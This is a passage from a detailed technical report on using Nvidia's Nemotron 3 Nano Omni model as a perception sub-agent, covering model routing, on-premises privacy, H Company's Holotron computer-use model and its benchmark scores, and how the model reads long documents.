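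The two GPT-4o rows are more useful because the large model is the same in both. GPT-4o did better with the image on three tests, by as much as 6.8 points on MMMU Pro, and MathVista was the only test where it did better with Qwen's text. So routing everything through a smaller model will probably reduce accuracy somewhat if the planner can already process the image well. A small helper makes a very large difference when the planner has no vision.

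Follow-up questions helped a little. When Qwen could reply only once, GPT-4o's score fell from 64.6 to 64.0 on MMMU and from 49.9 to 48.3 on MMMU Pro. A company that cannot make repeated calls could therefore keep most of the benefit with one well-designed request, at least for questions like these.

The team had also trained Qwen for the role on 12,145 synthetic conversations. This raised Qwen's own MMMU score only from 54.0 to 54.6, but raised the pair's score from 62.7 to 64.6. Testing Omni alone after retraining it as a sub-agent could therefore miss an improvement, so it makes sense to score it together with the planner.

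GPT-4o generated those conversations by playing both roles, and the team discarded any question that GPT-4o could not solve this way within eight attempts. It usually failed because the visual information was too complex or abstract to convey in text. A circuit diagram or a crowded floor plan might cause the same problem for Omni and its planner, and more training on conversations would not obviously fix it.

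The models in this study are now old. Omni alone scores 70.8 on MMMU, according to its technical report, higher than any system in the table. The exact scores are therefore a poor guide to how Omni would perform with a current planner, but the comparison between the two GPT-4o rows is still useful. The study used only still images, so it provides no evidence about calls or video.

*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) explores keeping perception and reasoning in one model instead. Its prompt makes a vision model alternate between blocks that record what is in the image and blocks that reason about it, and further training rewards the perception directly. The model can return to the image whenever a new question comes up during reasoning, without a handover. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL also does both jobs, and Dotson (2026) reports in *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models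 for agentic systems* that it can also use tools and handle multistep business workflows.

### Nvidia's case for small models in agents

A year before Omni, Nvidia researchers made a broader case for dividing work this way in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper that presents their own views. They argue that most of an agent's calls are narrow and repetitive, so a small model is good enough for them, and they recommend using small models by default and large ones sparingly.

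Cost is a large part of the paper's case for small models. It estimates that serving a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. A developer can also retrain a small model in a few GPU-hours. Since the surrounding software usually requires one fixed format, a small model trained on that format may work better than a large model that can write many. The company can also use each call as an example for further training, provided it may keep the data.

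The paper's main objection to using small models is that large models of the same generation have a better general understanding of language, which may help even on a narrow task. The paper replies that an agent's prompts already confine a large model to a small part of its abilities, so a small model trained for those prompts would be enough.

That reply works better for some perception jobs than others. Invoices from one supplier vary little, but a customer's screen could show almost anything, in any software, so no modest set of examples would cover it. The researchers discuss language models and say most of their arguments extend to vision-language models, but they do not test this.

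"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" classes most models under 10 billion parameters as small as of 2025, and Omni has about 30 billion. The paper's formal definition is looser, requiring only that a model fit on a common consumer device and respond quickly enough for one user. Omni's most compressed version may meet that definition, since it runs on a single high-end gaming card.

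### How a router chooses the model

In the NemoClaw example, the developer decided in advance to send images to Omni. A router instead chooses the model while the agent is running. Nvidia released an open-source router library, NeMo Switchyard, in August 2026 alongside Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The planner still determines when a recording needs to be examined, and Switchyard selects the model that handles the request.

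Nvidia describes several ways for Switchyard to decide:

- The LLM classifier uses a language model to judge the request, then keeps the session with the chosen model.
- The stage router checks recent tool activity at every turn. Severe errors or long, unproductive exploration favour a more capable model, while steady edits and passing tests favour a cheaper one.
- The escalation router starts with a cheap model. A judge model follows the work and transfers the session to a stronger model if the difficulty persists.
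- The prefill router needs training on past results. It uses signals from inside a model as that model processes the request, predicts how likely each candidate is to succeed, and weighs this against cost and delay.

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, tested the escalation router on 145 tasks, including customer support conversations. The router sent 7% of calls to Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest to Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. This cost 74% less than using Opus for everything, but accuracy fell by about six percentage points.

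The router, Switchyard, adds expense and delay. TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to stop AI costs skyrocketing with its new software router* reported that the judge model accounted for up to 21.2% of total spending in LangChain's test and added roughly 700 milliseconds of delay. The total cost varied between $2.16 and $3.61. LangChain advises against using Switchyard for short tasks or ones where delay matters, which would exclude many simple requests to a perception sub-agent, such as finding a button on a screen.

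Nvidia's account of Switchyard does not mention Omni, and the signals it describes suit coding better than perception. A router can detect from a failed test that a coding model is struggling, but a misread invoice number may produce no error, so an escalation router could leave the job with the model that misread it.

For most agents, a fixed rule that sends images, sound and video to Omni is simpler than a router and probably sufficient. A router would be more useful for choosing between Omni and a larger vision model when a page is difficult. Switchyard would suit this because it allows sub-agents to have their own pools of models. Nvidia also publishes an example called LLM Router, which accepts text and images and returns the name of a recommended model. According to Nvidia, it can classify the request with a small language model or use a trained network that works from numerical representations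 of the input.

### Keeping recordings on local machines

NemoClaw's routing system, which Nvidia calls a privacy router, has a different purpose. Nvidia promises in its technical post that when a company runs Omni through NemoClaw, "user video data never leaves local infrastructure". This is true only if the company configures NemoClaw to keep that data local.

Nvidia's *NemoClaw Inference Options* (2026) describes how an agent inside the sandbox reaches a model. The agent sends its model requests to a single address, "inference.local", and never contacts a provider directly. OpenShell, the security software around the sandbox, intercepts each request and forwards it to the provider the operator selected during setup. That provider can be a model on the company's own machine, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Nvidia's hosted service. Nvidia's description of this step doesn't mention any check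 for private information in the messages.

The protection is much stronger when the operator selects a local model. Nvidia's *Which Agent Runtime Ensures Model Inference Never Leaves the Operator’s Private Network?* (2026) lists three layers. The sandbox can make network calls only through OpenShell's gateway, the gateway forwards requests only to the local model, and the default policy blocks any outside address that the operator has not listed.

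In Nvidia's sub-agent guide, Super uses the normal route, but the vision sub-agent bypasses it and calls Nvidia's hosted copy of Omni directly. The operator has to supply an Nvidia key and allow the request in the network policy. A company that followed the guide exactly would send its images to Nvidia's servers. The example also stores the key in two files inside the sandbox, whereas the normal route keeps keys outside it.

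To keep recordings local, the company would have to run Omni on its own server and point the sub-agent to it. It could still use a cloud planner, but the gateway would then have to allow traffic to the cloud, so the guarantee that no request can leave the network would no longer cover the whole agent. If the planner also accepts images, the company would need a separate safeguard to stop the agent from attaching the original file. It may be too early to rely on NemoClaw for such safeguards, as Nvidia (2026) labels it alpha software that is "not production-ready".

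Even with all this in place, the cloud provider still receives a lot of information. In the support case, it gets the complaint, the logs, the planner's questions, the error message, the reference number and Omni's account of what the customer said. It does not get the customer's voice or the rest of the screen. Sending a full transcript would reveal much more, including any card number the customer read aloud.

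Short answers in fixed fields reveal the least to the planner, and a local program can mask an account number before Omni's reply leaves the local system. The program has to check every reply, because the planner can send Omni a follow-up question about the missing details.

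## What did H Company build for operating computers?

H Company, a French start-up, makes agents that operate software through the screen. It trained Omni further on its own data to make Holotron 3 Nano, which it released on 28 April 2026, the same day Nvidia released Omni. Holotron completes far more computer tasks than Omni. It reads the screen, as Nvidia proposed for Omni, but also chooses each click.

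### How an agent operates a computer

An agent can most easily use another program through an API, a connection made for software, but many older programs have none. LeMagIT's *H Company lance un modèle pour automatiser les logiciels métiers* reports that H Company wants its agents to use such programs as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and filling in forms, for example to process invoices.

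Suppose an agent has to enter an invoice in an old accounting program. The software around the model sends it a screenshot, the task and a record of the earlier steps. The model finds the button marked "New invoice" and outputs a line of text containing a click action and the button's coordinates. The software makes the click, waits a moment and sends a new screenshot. This loop repeats, with a click or some typing each time, until the model signals that the task is finished.

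The model also uses the new screenshot to check whether its last action worked. If a warning box has opened over the form, the model has to detect it and close it before typing anything else. If it misses the box, it may go through the whole invoice without entering any figures, then report success.

The loop depends on both grounding and navigation. Grounding means finding the exact place on the screen that an instruction refers to, such as a button. Navigation means deciding what to do next. A model with perfect grounding will still fail if it chooses the wrong action, such as opening the wrong menu.

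An earlier H Company agent, Surfer-H, divided its work among separate models. According to H Company's *Holo1 7B*, a policy model planned and made decisions, a localizer found things on the screen, and a validator checked the answer. Nvidia's proposal for Omni looks a lot like this, with Omni as the localizer and a larger planner as the policy model.

### Why resolution matters

A full HD screenshot (1920 by 1080 pixels) comes to about 8,100 patches, or 2,025 tokens after merging. Roughly 130 screenshots would fill Omni's context window. If the agent also adds 500 tokens of reasoning and actions at each step, the window would fill after about 100 steps.

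That is plenty for entering an invoice, but a long job across several programs could reach the limit. A developer can delete old screenshots to make room, but the agent then has to rely on its own notes for what they showed.

Shrinking the screenshots saves tokens, as it did with the video frames in the support case. Halving their width and height lets four times as many fit in the same number of tokens. It also shrinks a 16-pixel-wide icon to 8 pixels. A person can tell from a blurry screenshot that a spreadsheet is open, but clicking on the right cell takes much more detail.

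According to *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, the model accepts up to 13,312 patches per image, which is more than enough to process a full HD screenshot without shrinking it. Nvidia confirms that H Company's agent uses full HD. A 4K screenshot (3840 by 2160 pixels) would need 32,400 patches, so the software would have to crop it or shrink it to about 64% of its original width and height.

H Company (2026) had run into the same difficulty with an earlier model, Holo2, and noted that small items on 4K screens are hard to pinpoint. The company had the model refine each predicted location over several attempts, which improved accuracy by a relative 10 to 20%. But each attempt takes time, and an agent may need to find dozens of items in one task.

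### From Omni to Holotron 3 Nano

H Company had already retrained Omni's predecessor, Nemotron Nano V2 VL, to make Holotron-12B. According to H Company's *Holotron-12B* (2026), the company trained it on about 14 billion tokens of examples of finding items on screens and navigating software. The model's success rate on WebVoyager, a test of tasks on websites, rose from 35.1% to 80.5%, close to the 80.2% scored by H Company's own Holo2-8B.

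Nvidia's model appealed to H Company because it handles long histories efficiently. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, attention layers store data about every earlier token, so each new screenshot takes up more memory. Nvidia combined a limited number of attention layers with Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size record however long the history gets, so a server can run more agents at once. In a test with three full HD images per request and up to 100 requests at once, Holotron-12B processed 8,900 tokens per second on one H100 processor, while Holo2-8B levelled off at 5,100.

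To make Holotron 3 Nano, H Company trained Omni on 52 billion tokens, nearly four times as many as it had used for Holotron-12B. H Company's *Holotron3* (2026) reports that the final version took about 3,000 H100-hours on 128 processors, or roughly one day. Even at an assumed $5 per processor-hour, that would cost about $15,000.

Most companies could afford that, but they would not have the data. H Company has not released Holotron's training data, which it describes only as a "proprietary data mixture". It has disclosed more about Holo3, a family of models it released a month before Holotron. According to H Company's *Holo3* (2026), coding agents built imitation business websites, along with tasks to do on them and scripts to check the results. H Company trained Holo3 partly in these environments. It may have used some of the same material for Holotron, but the Holotron announcement does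 not cover this.

### Why Holotron is more than a perception sub-agent

H Company calls Holotron 3 Nano a "policy model", meaning it chooses the agent's actions. In the invoice example, Holotron decides to click the "New invoice" button and outputs the click. A perception sub-agent would only report where the button is and leave the decision to the planner.

Nvidia obscures this difference in its launch post, where it says that Omni "powers the perception loop" for agents that navigate graphical interfaces and gives H Company's agent as the example. Omni does supply Holotron's ability to read a screen. But H Company trained Holotron specifically to choose actions, so its success is weak evidence for the division of labour that Nvidia recommends.

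Combining the roles reduces the number of model calls. If a separate planner chose every action, each step would take at least two calls, one to read the screen and one to decide, so 30 steps would take at least 60 calls instead of 30. The extra calls are tolerable when an agent has a question about one screenshot, but they make it slow when the screen changes after every click.

A policy model can still work under a larger planner, but at a different level. The planner could hand it a complete job, such as entering the invoice, and wait for the result. H Company later offered its agents in roughly this form. Its *Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a managed service, launched in July, that customers can connect to Claude or the coding tool Cursor. H Company's agent then returns finished work to the other model, which doesn't need to follow every screen.

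### What Holotron can do

H Company compared Holotron with the original Omni on seven tests. The table shows H Company's scores, which are the percentage of tasks completed, except for OSWorld-G and ScreenSpot-Pro, where they are the percentage of items the model located correctly.

| Test | Omni | Holotron 3 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 49.8 | 76.7 |
| E-commerce | 34.4 | 92.2 |
| Business software | 28.6 | 85.5 |
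| Collaboration | 23.6 | 68.5 |
| Multi-app work | 3.97 | 27.0 |
| OSWorld-G | 67.3 | 72.0 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 55.4 | 55.9 |

OSWorld-Verified is the best known of these. According to *Holo3-122B-A10B*, an entry on the AI agent tracking site gentic.news, it has 369 tasks on a working Ubuntu desktop, including file handling, spreadsheets and system settings. Its maintainers created the "Verified" version in July 2025 by fixing more than 300 faults in the original tasks. Gentic.news reports a human baseline of 72.4%, slightly below Holotron's score.

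Nvidia reports a score of 47.4 for Omni on OSWorld, slightly below the 49.8 that H Company reports. The two companies may have used different versions of the test or different software around the model. The gap is small compared with the improvement of almost 27 points after H Company's training.

H Company also claims that Holotron matches Claude Sonnet 4.7, at 78.0%, and GPT-5.5, at 78.7%. That seems fair, because the difference between Holotron and GPT-5.5 is only about seven of the 369 tasks. By the same reasoning, Holotron did not improve on the accuracy of H Company's own Holo3-35B-A3B, which is about the same size, came out four weeks earlier and had already scored 77.8%.

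The company argues instead that Holotron gives better performance for its price, and supports this by plotting OSWorld scores against the cost of output tokens. That is an odd measure for a computer-use agent, because a click takes only a few output tokens, plus any reasoning, while every screenshot adds about 2,000 input tokens. A buyer would learn more from the total cost of a completed task.

### The business tests

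The four business categories come from H Corporate Benchmarks, a set of 486 tasks that H Company designed. Holotron does far better than Omni on these tasks, especially in e-commerce, but the difference probably overstates what another company would gain by switching from Omni. H Company makes both the training data and the tests, so Holotron may have learned habits that particularly suit the tests.

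Some of the improvement may also come from learning to work with H Company's software. A model has to produce clicks in the format the software expects, and Omni had no special training in H Company's format. H Company reported in June that strong results in one setup often failed to carry over to another. A company with its own agent software should test Holotron in that software before relying on these scores.

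Multi-app work remained difficult. In H Company's example, the agent has to find equipment prices in a PDF, compare them with each employee's remaining budget, and email everyone an approval or a rejection. An early mistake, such as a misread price, affects every later step. The two scores are consistent with Omni completing 5 of 126 tasks and Holotron completing 34. That is a big improvement, but Holotron still failed nearly three-quarters of the tasks, so someone would need to check its work.

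### What the extra training changed

The results suggest that Omni was already fairly good at grounding and that H Company mainly taught it to act over many steps. Holotron gained only half a point on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests grounding on detailed professional screens, but the share of desktop tasks completed rose by more than half. Nvidia's own ScreenSpot-Pro scores for Omni, 57.8 with reasoning and 59.3 without, are slightly higher than Holotron's.

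Omni's training helps explain this, because Nvidia had included about 7,000 exercises in predicting where to click on desktop, mobile and web screenshots. Nvidia's previous model scored only 5.5 on ScreenSpot-Pro with reasoning turned on, so Nvidia had made most of the progress in grounding before H Company began.

H Company built Holotron-12B from that previous model, whose grounding was poor, and reported substantial improvements in both grounding and navigation. With Omni, similar training improved navigation far more than grounding. This may be because Omni had already learned much of what H Company's grounding examples could teach it, although the two projects also differed in model design and amount of data.

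A small improvement at each step can produce a large improvement over a whole task. Suppose every task takes 15 steps and any mistake causes the task to fail. A model would have to get about 95.5% of its steps right to complete 49.8% of tasks, and about 98.2% to complete 76.7%. These figures are not measurements of Omni or Holotron, since real agents can recover from some mistakes and tasks vary in length. But they show how a model could become much more useful without getting better at finding buttons.

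Holotron still misses about 44% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, although its score on OSWorld-G, another grounding test, rose by 4.7 points. H Company's much larger Holo2-235B-A22B had reached 78.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro in February, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Omni's limit on image size may be part of the problem, because the software has to shrink very detailed screens to fit.

The original Omni finds items on detailed screens about as well as Holotron does, so a company that wants only a perception sub-agent would gain little there from H Company's training. The case for Holotron is much stronger if the model has to operate the software.

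### How much faster it is

Speed was the main reason to choose Holotron over Holo3. H Company tested both on two H100 processors handling ten requests at once. Holotron was about 30% faster, at 16,800 tokens per second compared with 13,000 for Holo3. The average request took 16 seconds with Holotron and 22 with Holo3.

This was a smaller advantage than Holotron-12B had over Holo2-8B. H Company points out that Qwen3.5, the family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba on which it built Holo3, also has a hybrid design, so that benefit was no longer exclusive to Nvidia's model.

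The improvement was smaller again in HoloTab, H Company's Chrome extension. The model's average time per step fell 15%, from 2.0 seconds with Holo3 Flash to 1.7 seconds with Holotron, which saves nine seconds over a 30-step task. Pages still take as long to load, so the user would notice an improvement of somewhat less than 15%.

These figures make the launch claims of Gautier Cloix, H Company's chief executive, look overblown. He said that "you can't wait seconds for a model to interpret a screen" and called the change a "fundamental shift". Cutting the wait from 2.0 seconds to 1.7 is an improvement, but hardly a fundamental one.

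Cloix also said that Omni let agents rapidly interpret full HD screen recordings, which had not been practical before. H Company's results don't cover this, as they all concern agents that work from screenshots. The company had already used full HD still images, three per request, in its speed test of Holotron-12B. Video would be a more significant advance, but at one full HD frame per second, with Omni merging frames in pairs, a recording of a little over four minutes would fill the context window.

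HoloTab has a feature that requires a model to process video. Journal du Net's *HoloTab*, a review of the extension, describes how users can record themselves doing a task in the browser, after which the AI learns from the video how to repeat it. The review does not identify the model that processes the recording.

### What happened to Holotron

Holotron soon became a minor part of HoloTab. When Journal du Net reviewed the extension in June, it offered three models: Holo3 Pro for the hardest tasks, Holo3.1 Flash for simple ones, and Holotron 3 Nano, an older option for very basic tasks. The reviewer found Holo3.1 Flash just as fast as Holotron and preferred it for everyday use. If the two were equally fast, Holotron had lost its main advantage within about two months.

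The extension can run in a supervised mode, where the user approves every action, or an autonomous one, where it stops only at login forms and before payments. The autonomous mode is far more convenient but leaves more room for error, including when a web page contains text written to mislead the agent.

Few people seem to have downloaded Holotron to run themselves. In June, H Company's Hugging Face page for the model showed 419 downloads over the previous month. That figure excludes people who used it through HoloTab, so it is a poor measure of total use, but it gives no reason to think that many companies were building on the model.

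H Company's newer models came from its other line of development. *Holo3.1* (2026), published on 2 June, describes a family of models built on Qwen, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters. The models improved most on phones. On AndroidWorld, a test of tasks on Android devices, the largest version scored 79.3%, up from 67% for Holo3.

H Company continued to work with Nvidia, but on making its own models run faster. Together they improved the agent software for Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computer. These improvements and a compressed version of Holo3.1 cut the average time per step from 6.8 seconds to 3.3. A company could now keep its screenshots on its own premises and run a capable agent without Nvidia's model.

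The managed service launched in July also ran on the Holo3 generation. H Company advertised a score of 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified, nearly four points above Holotron's.

*Holo4* (Theillard, 2026) announced the next generation on 28 September. H Company offers its two open-weight models for writing code and calling tools as well as operating a screen. One has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The Qwen model behind Holo3 has the same counts, whereas Omni has about 30 billion parameters in total, so H Company probably stayed with Qwen. The other model has 27 billion parameters, and H Company recommends it for complex tasks and unfamiliar software.

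In October, H Company's developer site offered Holo4, Holo3.1 and the older Holo3 models, but did not list Holotron. Developers who wanted Holotron would have to download its weights and run it on their own servers. H Company recommends starting new projects with Holo4.

This is very different from what H Company expected in the spring. In March, it said that a model built on Omni would take Holotron "beyond research and into a commercial application". In April, it planned to continue with the larger Nemotron 3 models, Super and Ultra. Both are text models, so H Company would have had to add vision first. No Holotron model based on Super or Ultra is known.

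H Company adopted Omni in April and offered customers a working product based on it. By October, the company had moved its main products to other models. Nvidia's launch list is still accurate about the April adoption, but it doesn't show the later move.

### Computer-use scores in late 2026

Holotron's 76.7% on OSWorld no longer stands out. In August, *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (赵, 2026) reported that an agent from the Chinese company Shizai had taken first place on the leaderboard with 90.2%. That score is for a complete agent, which may use more than one model, so it isn't directly comparable to Holotron's.

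Scores this high make OSWorld less useful for choosing between products, and they can mislead readers about how well agents handle ordinary work. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that OSWorld and similar tests suited the agents too well. The tests mostly used static environments, with clean text descriptions of the screen and a small set of permitted actions. The best model in July completed only 20.6% of the much longer tasks in OSWorld-V2.

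H Company's own tests show the same pattern, with Holotron doing well within a single application and badly when a job involves several. A newer benchmark, OS-Omni, tests agents across Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Ellis reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* that agents in the study, published on 27 November, were still well behind people on long tasks.

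## How does the model read documents for an agent?

Omni reads a document as a set of page images and answers questions about it in text. In Nvidia's tests, it is very good at questions about a single page but gets only a little over half right when the document is long. An agent that works with contracts or annual reports will often need answers about long documents.

### From a PDF to an answer

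Suppose a purchasing agent has to check an invoice for 600 boxes at £1.32 each against a 100-page scanned contract. The planner needs to know which price applies, so it asks Omni:

1. A script converts each page of the PDF to an image. The sample script in Nvidia's *nemotron-3-nano-omni-30b-a3b-reasoning* (2026) does this at 150 dots per inch (DPI).
2. The agent's software labels each image with its page number and sends them all with the question: what is the price per box for 600 boxes delivered in March?
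3. Omni finds a table on page 31 that gives £1.32 for orders of 500 or more. It also finds an amendment on page 88 that lowers this to £1.20, with a stamp showing that the change took effect in February.
4. Omni returns the price, the date and both page numbers as JSON.
5. The planner compares this with the invoice, works out that the supplier has overcharged by £72, and holds the payment.

Plain text would suit a summary better than JSON. A page's printed number often differs from its position in the file, so it should be clear which one the page labels use.

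Nvidia's sample script instead sends each page in a separate request, with reasoning off, and joins the replies into one file. This works for summarising individual pages, but Omni never receives pages 31 and 88 together, so the planner would have to work out from the summaries that the amendment overrides the table.

### What the page image adds

A text extractor may turn a price table into a string of numbers, with no sign of which price belongs to which quantity. It would probably miss a stamp too, and it could not describe a bar chart or a crossed-out clause.

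Nvidia's researchers ran into this limit while making training data for Omni. In *Training a VLM to Understand Long Documents*, Mulepati, Rintamaki and colleagues first trained an early version of Omni on questions written from extracted text alone. Its score on MMLongBench-Doc, which tests models with questions about long PDFs, rose from about 26% to 28%. The score reached 37% after they added questions that a vision model had written from images of charts, tables and diagrams.

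Many pages don't need to be read as images, though. The team also had a model sort 8.2 million pages from PDFs on the web, and it classified 72% as having nothing that required visual reasoning. Most of those were plain text or had only decorative pictures. If a contract already contains digital text, a company could extract it and send images only for pages with tables, charts or signatures. A 500-word page takes about 700 tokens as text, less than half as many as it takes as an image.

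### How many pages fit

A page image of 1024 by 1536 pixels has 6,144 patches (64 by 96), which merge into 1,536 tokens. At that size, 32 pages take about 49,000 tokens and the 100-page contract takes about 154,000.

For long documents, Nvidia recommends a total limit of 210,000 tokens, including up to 20,480 for Omni's reasoning and answer. That leaves about 189,500 for the pages and the question.

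| Page image | Tokens per page | Tokens for 100 pages | Pages that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1536 pixels | 1,536 | 153,600 | 123 |
| US Letter at 150 DPI | about 2,050 | about 205,000 | 92 |
| Largest image Omni accepts | 3,328 | 332,800 | 56 |

A US Letter page reaches the maximum size at about 190 DPI. Scanning at 300 DPI therefore doesn't help by itself, because the software has to shrink the page. For very small print, the company could cut each 300 DPI page in half and send two images. This would preserve about 270 DPI but double the maximum number of tokens per page.

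Server settings can lower these limits. Nvidia's general example command caps the total at 131,072 tokens, enough for about 70 of the smaller pages. Its command for the DGX Spark desktop computer allows only one image per request, so anyone who copied it could not send the whole contract at once.

*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* reports that the model, running on one Nvidia B200 server processor, began its output about 1.3 seconds after receiving 32 pages of 1024 by 1536 pixels each. Reasoning can take far longer, about half a minute for the recommended maximum of 16,384 reasoning tokens at the 500 tokens per second that Nvidia reports for a single user.

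### Whole file or selected pages

Sending the whole file is safest when the answer may depend on a page nobody thought to look for. A search for "price per box" would find the table on page 31 but could easily miss an amendment that mentions only "the rates in Schedule B". Counting the appendices or listing every right to terminate also requires the whole document.

The drawback is having to resend every page with each question. Ten questions about the contract would take about 1.5 million tokens, unless the server can reuse pages it has already processed. Retrieving three pages for each question would take about 46,000 tokens in total. Retrieval makes sense when a company asks many questions about the same file and each answer, such as a delivery address, is in one place. It is necessary when the file is too long for the context window.

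A company can also combine the two. Omni first summarises every page separately, as in Nvidia's sample script, and the planner uses the summaries to choose which pages Omni should read together. The first pass still processes all 100 pages, but only once. Its prompt should ask for amendments and references to other pages, or the summaries may leave out the links the planner needs.

Shrinking the pages until they all fit is a poor alternative. When Mulepati and colleagues added annual reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission to the training data, some were so long that fitting them into a fixed context made the images too small and hurt training. The team had to cap the number of pages and lengthen the context.

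### How Nvidia trained Omni on long documents

The last supervised stage of Omni's training extended its context from 49,152 tokens to 262,144. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* reports that this stage used about 34 billion tokens, 91% of them from long visual material. The documents ran from 10 pages to more than 100 and included academic papers, financial reports and presentations. The average visual example had about 61,000 tokens, or about 40 pages at 1024 by 1536 pixels. So the 100-page contract is within the range Omni trained on, but much longer than the average example.

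Nvidia also generated about 11.4 million synthetic question-and-answer pairs about documents for the training mix. Mulepati and colleagues describe the process in an account Nvidia published on launch day. The early version of Omni scored badly because it answered "Unanswerable" to almost every question.

Training on questions about whole documents improved reasoning across pages the most. The team had first used a model to write questions from two to eight consecutive pages at a time, so the questions could not cover facts about a whole report, such as how many appendices it has. They then gave a larger model every page of a PDF and prompted it to write questions that needed evidence from more than one page. With the new data, the early Omni's overall score rose to 53%, and its score on multi-page questions rose from 26% to 44%.

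Two later changes brought the overall score to 55.7%. The team wrote reasoning examples of scanning all the pages before answering, because the model sometimes stopped at the first relevant passage. They also had a model from a different family judge the questions and answers, and removed about 10% of them. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 59.0%.

Drawing boxes around parts of a page did not help the question-writing models, because a box labelled "image" might contain a chart or a company logo. Requiring those models to write in JSON also backfired, because they used part of their reasoning on fitting the format. Omni may have the same weakness. If its JSON answers are poor, a developer could try asking for plain text and then converting it to JSON.

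Teaching Omni when to decline was also difficult. Training it on questions paired with the wrong images reduced made-up answers and, to the team's surprise, improved answers to ordinary questions. But "Not answerable" is short and easy to repeat, and the model overused it partway through reinforcement learning. Overall accuracy dipped, then recovered.

The account is unusually frank, but the team often made several changes at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of each. The team used MMLongBench-Doc as its main target throughout. It looked for benchmark documents in the training data and found negligible overlap in the questions. But it chose new data to fix failures on this benchmark, so Omni may do worse on documents that differ from the ones tested.

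A company can generate similar questions from its own PDFs with the nine scripts in Nvidia's *Long-Document SDG*. For whole-document questions, the scripts default to an older model than the one Mulepati and colleagues credit with the breakthrough. The optional last script sends material to an outside provider's model for judging, so a company with confidential contracts should skip it.

### One page and many pages

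The released version of Omni scored 57.5 on MMLongBench-Doc, slightly below the best development run. These are Nvidia's scores for the released model, out of 100:

| Test | Material | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | Single pages | 93.3 | 95.6 |
| ChartQA | Charts | 89.9 | 90.3 |
| CharXiv, descriptive questions | Scientific charts | 81.9 | 88.9 |
| CharXiv, reasoning questions | Scientific charts | 49.1 | 63.6 |
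| OCR-Reasoning | Images with a lot of text | 22.2 | 54.1 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | Long PDFs | 46.1 | 57.5 |

Reasoning makes little difference when Omni only has to find something on a page, but a large one when it has to combine several things. A developer could reasonably turn it off for reading an invoice number and on for working out which contract price applies. Limiting the reasoning also helps. In a separate comparison, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* reports a score of 56.8 on MMLongBench-Doc with a limit of about 13,000 reasoning tokens and 54.5 without one. The limit may have helped by cutting off repetitive loops.

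The DocVQA score probably overstates Omni's ability a little. Nvidia lists almost 36,000 DocVQA samples among its training data, presumably from the dataset's training split, so Omni was trained on the same kind of page it was tested on. A company's own forms may be less like those pages.

Difficulty combining pages seems to explain only part of the gap between Omni's scores of 95.6 on single images and 57.5 on long documents. In the best development run, the model got 64.9% of MMLongBench-Doc questions right when the evidence was on one page and 48.4% when it was on several. Even an answer on one page seems to be much harder to find in a long file than in a single image, although the two tests also ask different questions.

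This is a good reason to retrieve pages where possible. The planner could also split a multi-page question into single-page ones. For example, it could request the price on page 31, then any change on page 88, and compare them itself. Nvidia has not published a test of this approach. For anything that leads to a payment, the company would still need to check the values Omni extracts.

A larger model does better, but long documents remain hard. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that a compressed version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which has four times as many active parameters as Omni, scored 62.8 on MMLongBench-Doc, only about five points above Omni. The same version had a much larger advantage on charts, scoring 79.9 on CharXiv's reasoning questions, about 16 points above Omni.

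### Tests by other companies

The most detailed outside test of Omni on documents comes from Stockmark, a Japanese AI company. In *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader*, Chen, Aida and colleagues (2026) tested it on answering questions about Japanese documents and on parsing, which meant converting a whole page to JSON with the type, position and contents of every element.

Omni answered questions well, averaging 0.863 out of 1 on three tests. It scored 0.883 on charts and tables from Japanese investor materials, even though Nvidia supports the model only in English.

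Omni was much weaker at parsing, scoring 70.4 out of 100 while three other open models scored between 81.4 and 84.3. Its text needed roughly 35 character corrections per 100 characters, compared with 12 for the best of the three, Qwen3.6-27B. That model uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token, so it needs far more computation than Omni. Still, an agent may get better results by asking Omni for a particular fact than by having it transcribe the page.

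Stockmark then retrained Omni, which raised its parsing score to 87.7, the highest in the comparison, but lowered its question-answering average to 0.825. In one experiment, the team trained Omni to write the JSON without reasoning first. The parsing score rose to 87.6, but the score for questions about business documents fell from 0.895 to 0.384. A company that retrains Omni for one document task should therefore test it again on all the others.

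These results may not carry over to a company's own files. The parsing test consists of 520 synthetic Japanese-language pages that Stockmark made itself. Nvidia supplied the computing power, so the study is not fully independent.

No known outside test has published scores for Omni on English contracts, invoices or financial filings. Eka Care ran an early test on Indian lab reports but gave no figures. Nvidia's list of synthetic training data includes 4,817 invoice samples and 3,852 samples from a set of financial tables. The list has no set devoted to contracts, although the PDFs from the web may well include some contracts.

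A company would have to run its own test, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) offers a useful design, although it does not cover Omni. The study tested several models on extracting the payee, amount, date and bank from cheques as JSON. Every model received the same prompt and the same 750 test cheques, which were separate from the 2,998 used for training. The study also included a simple system with no language model, which read the text and picked out the fields with hand-coded rules. For invoices that always follow the same template, a company should check that Omni beats such a system before paying to run it.

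## How does the model follow calls, meetings and video for an agent?

Omni converts a recording's sound and picture into one chronological sequence of tokens, so it can connect what someone said with what was on the screen. It transcribes clear English well, but it answered only 55.4% of questions correctly on WorldSense, a test that requires both sound and picture. An agent can reasonably use it to find moments in a recording worth checking, but should not act on Omni's description alone.

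### From a recording to one sequence

Suppose an agent is writing the minutes of a project meeting. A manager moves the cursor to the third of five projects on a slide and says "let's drop this one". The agent's planner needs the name of the project to close.

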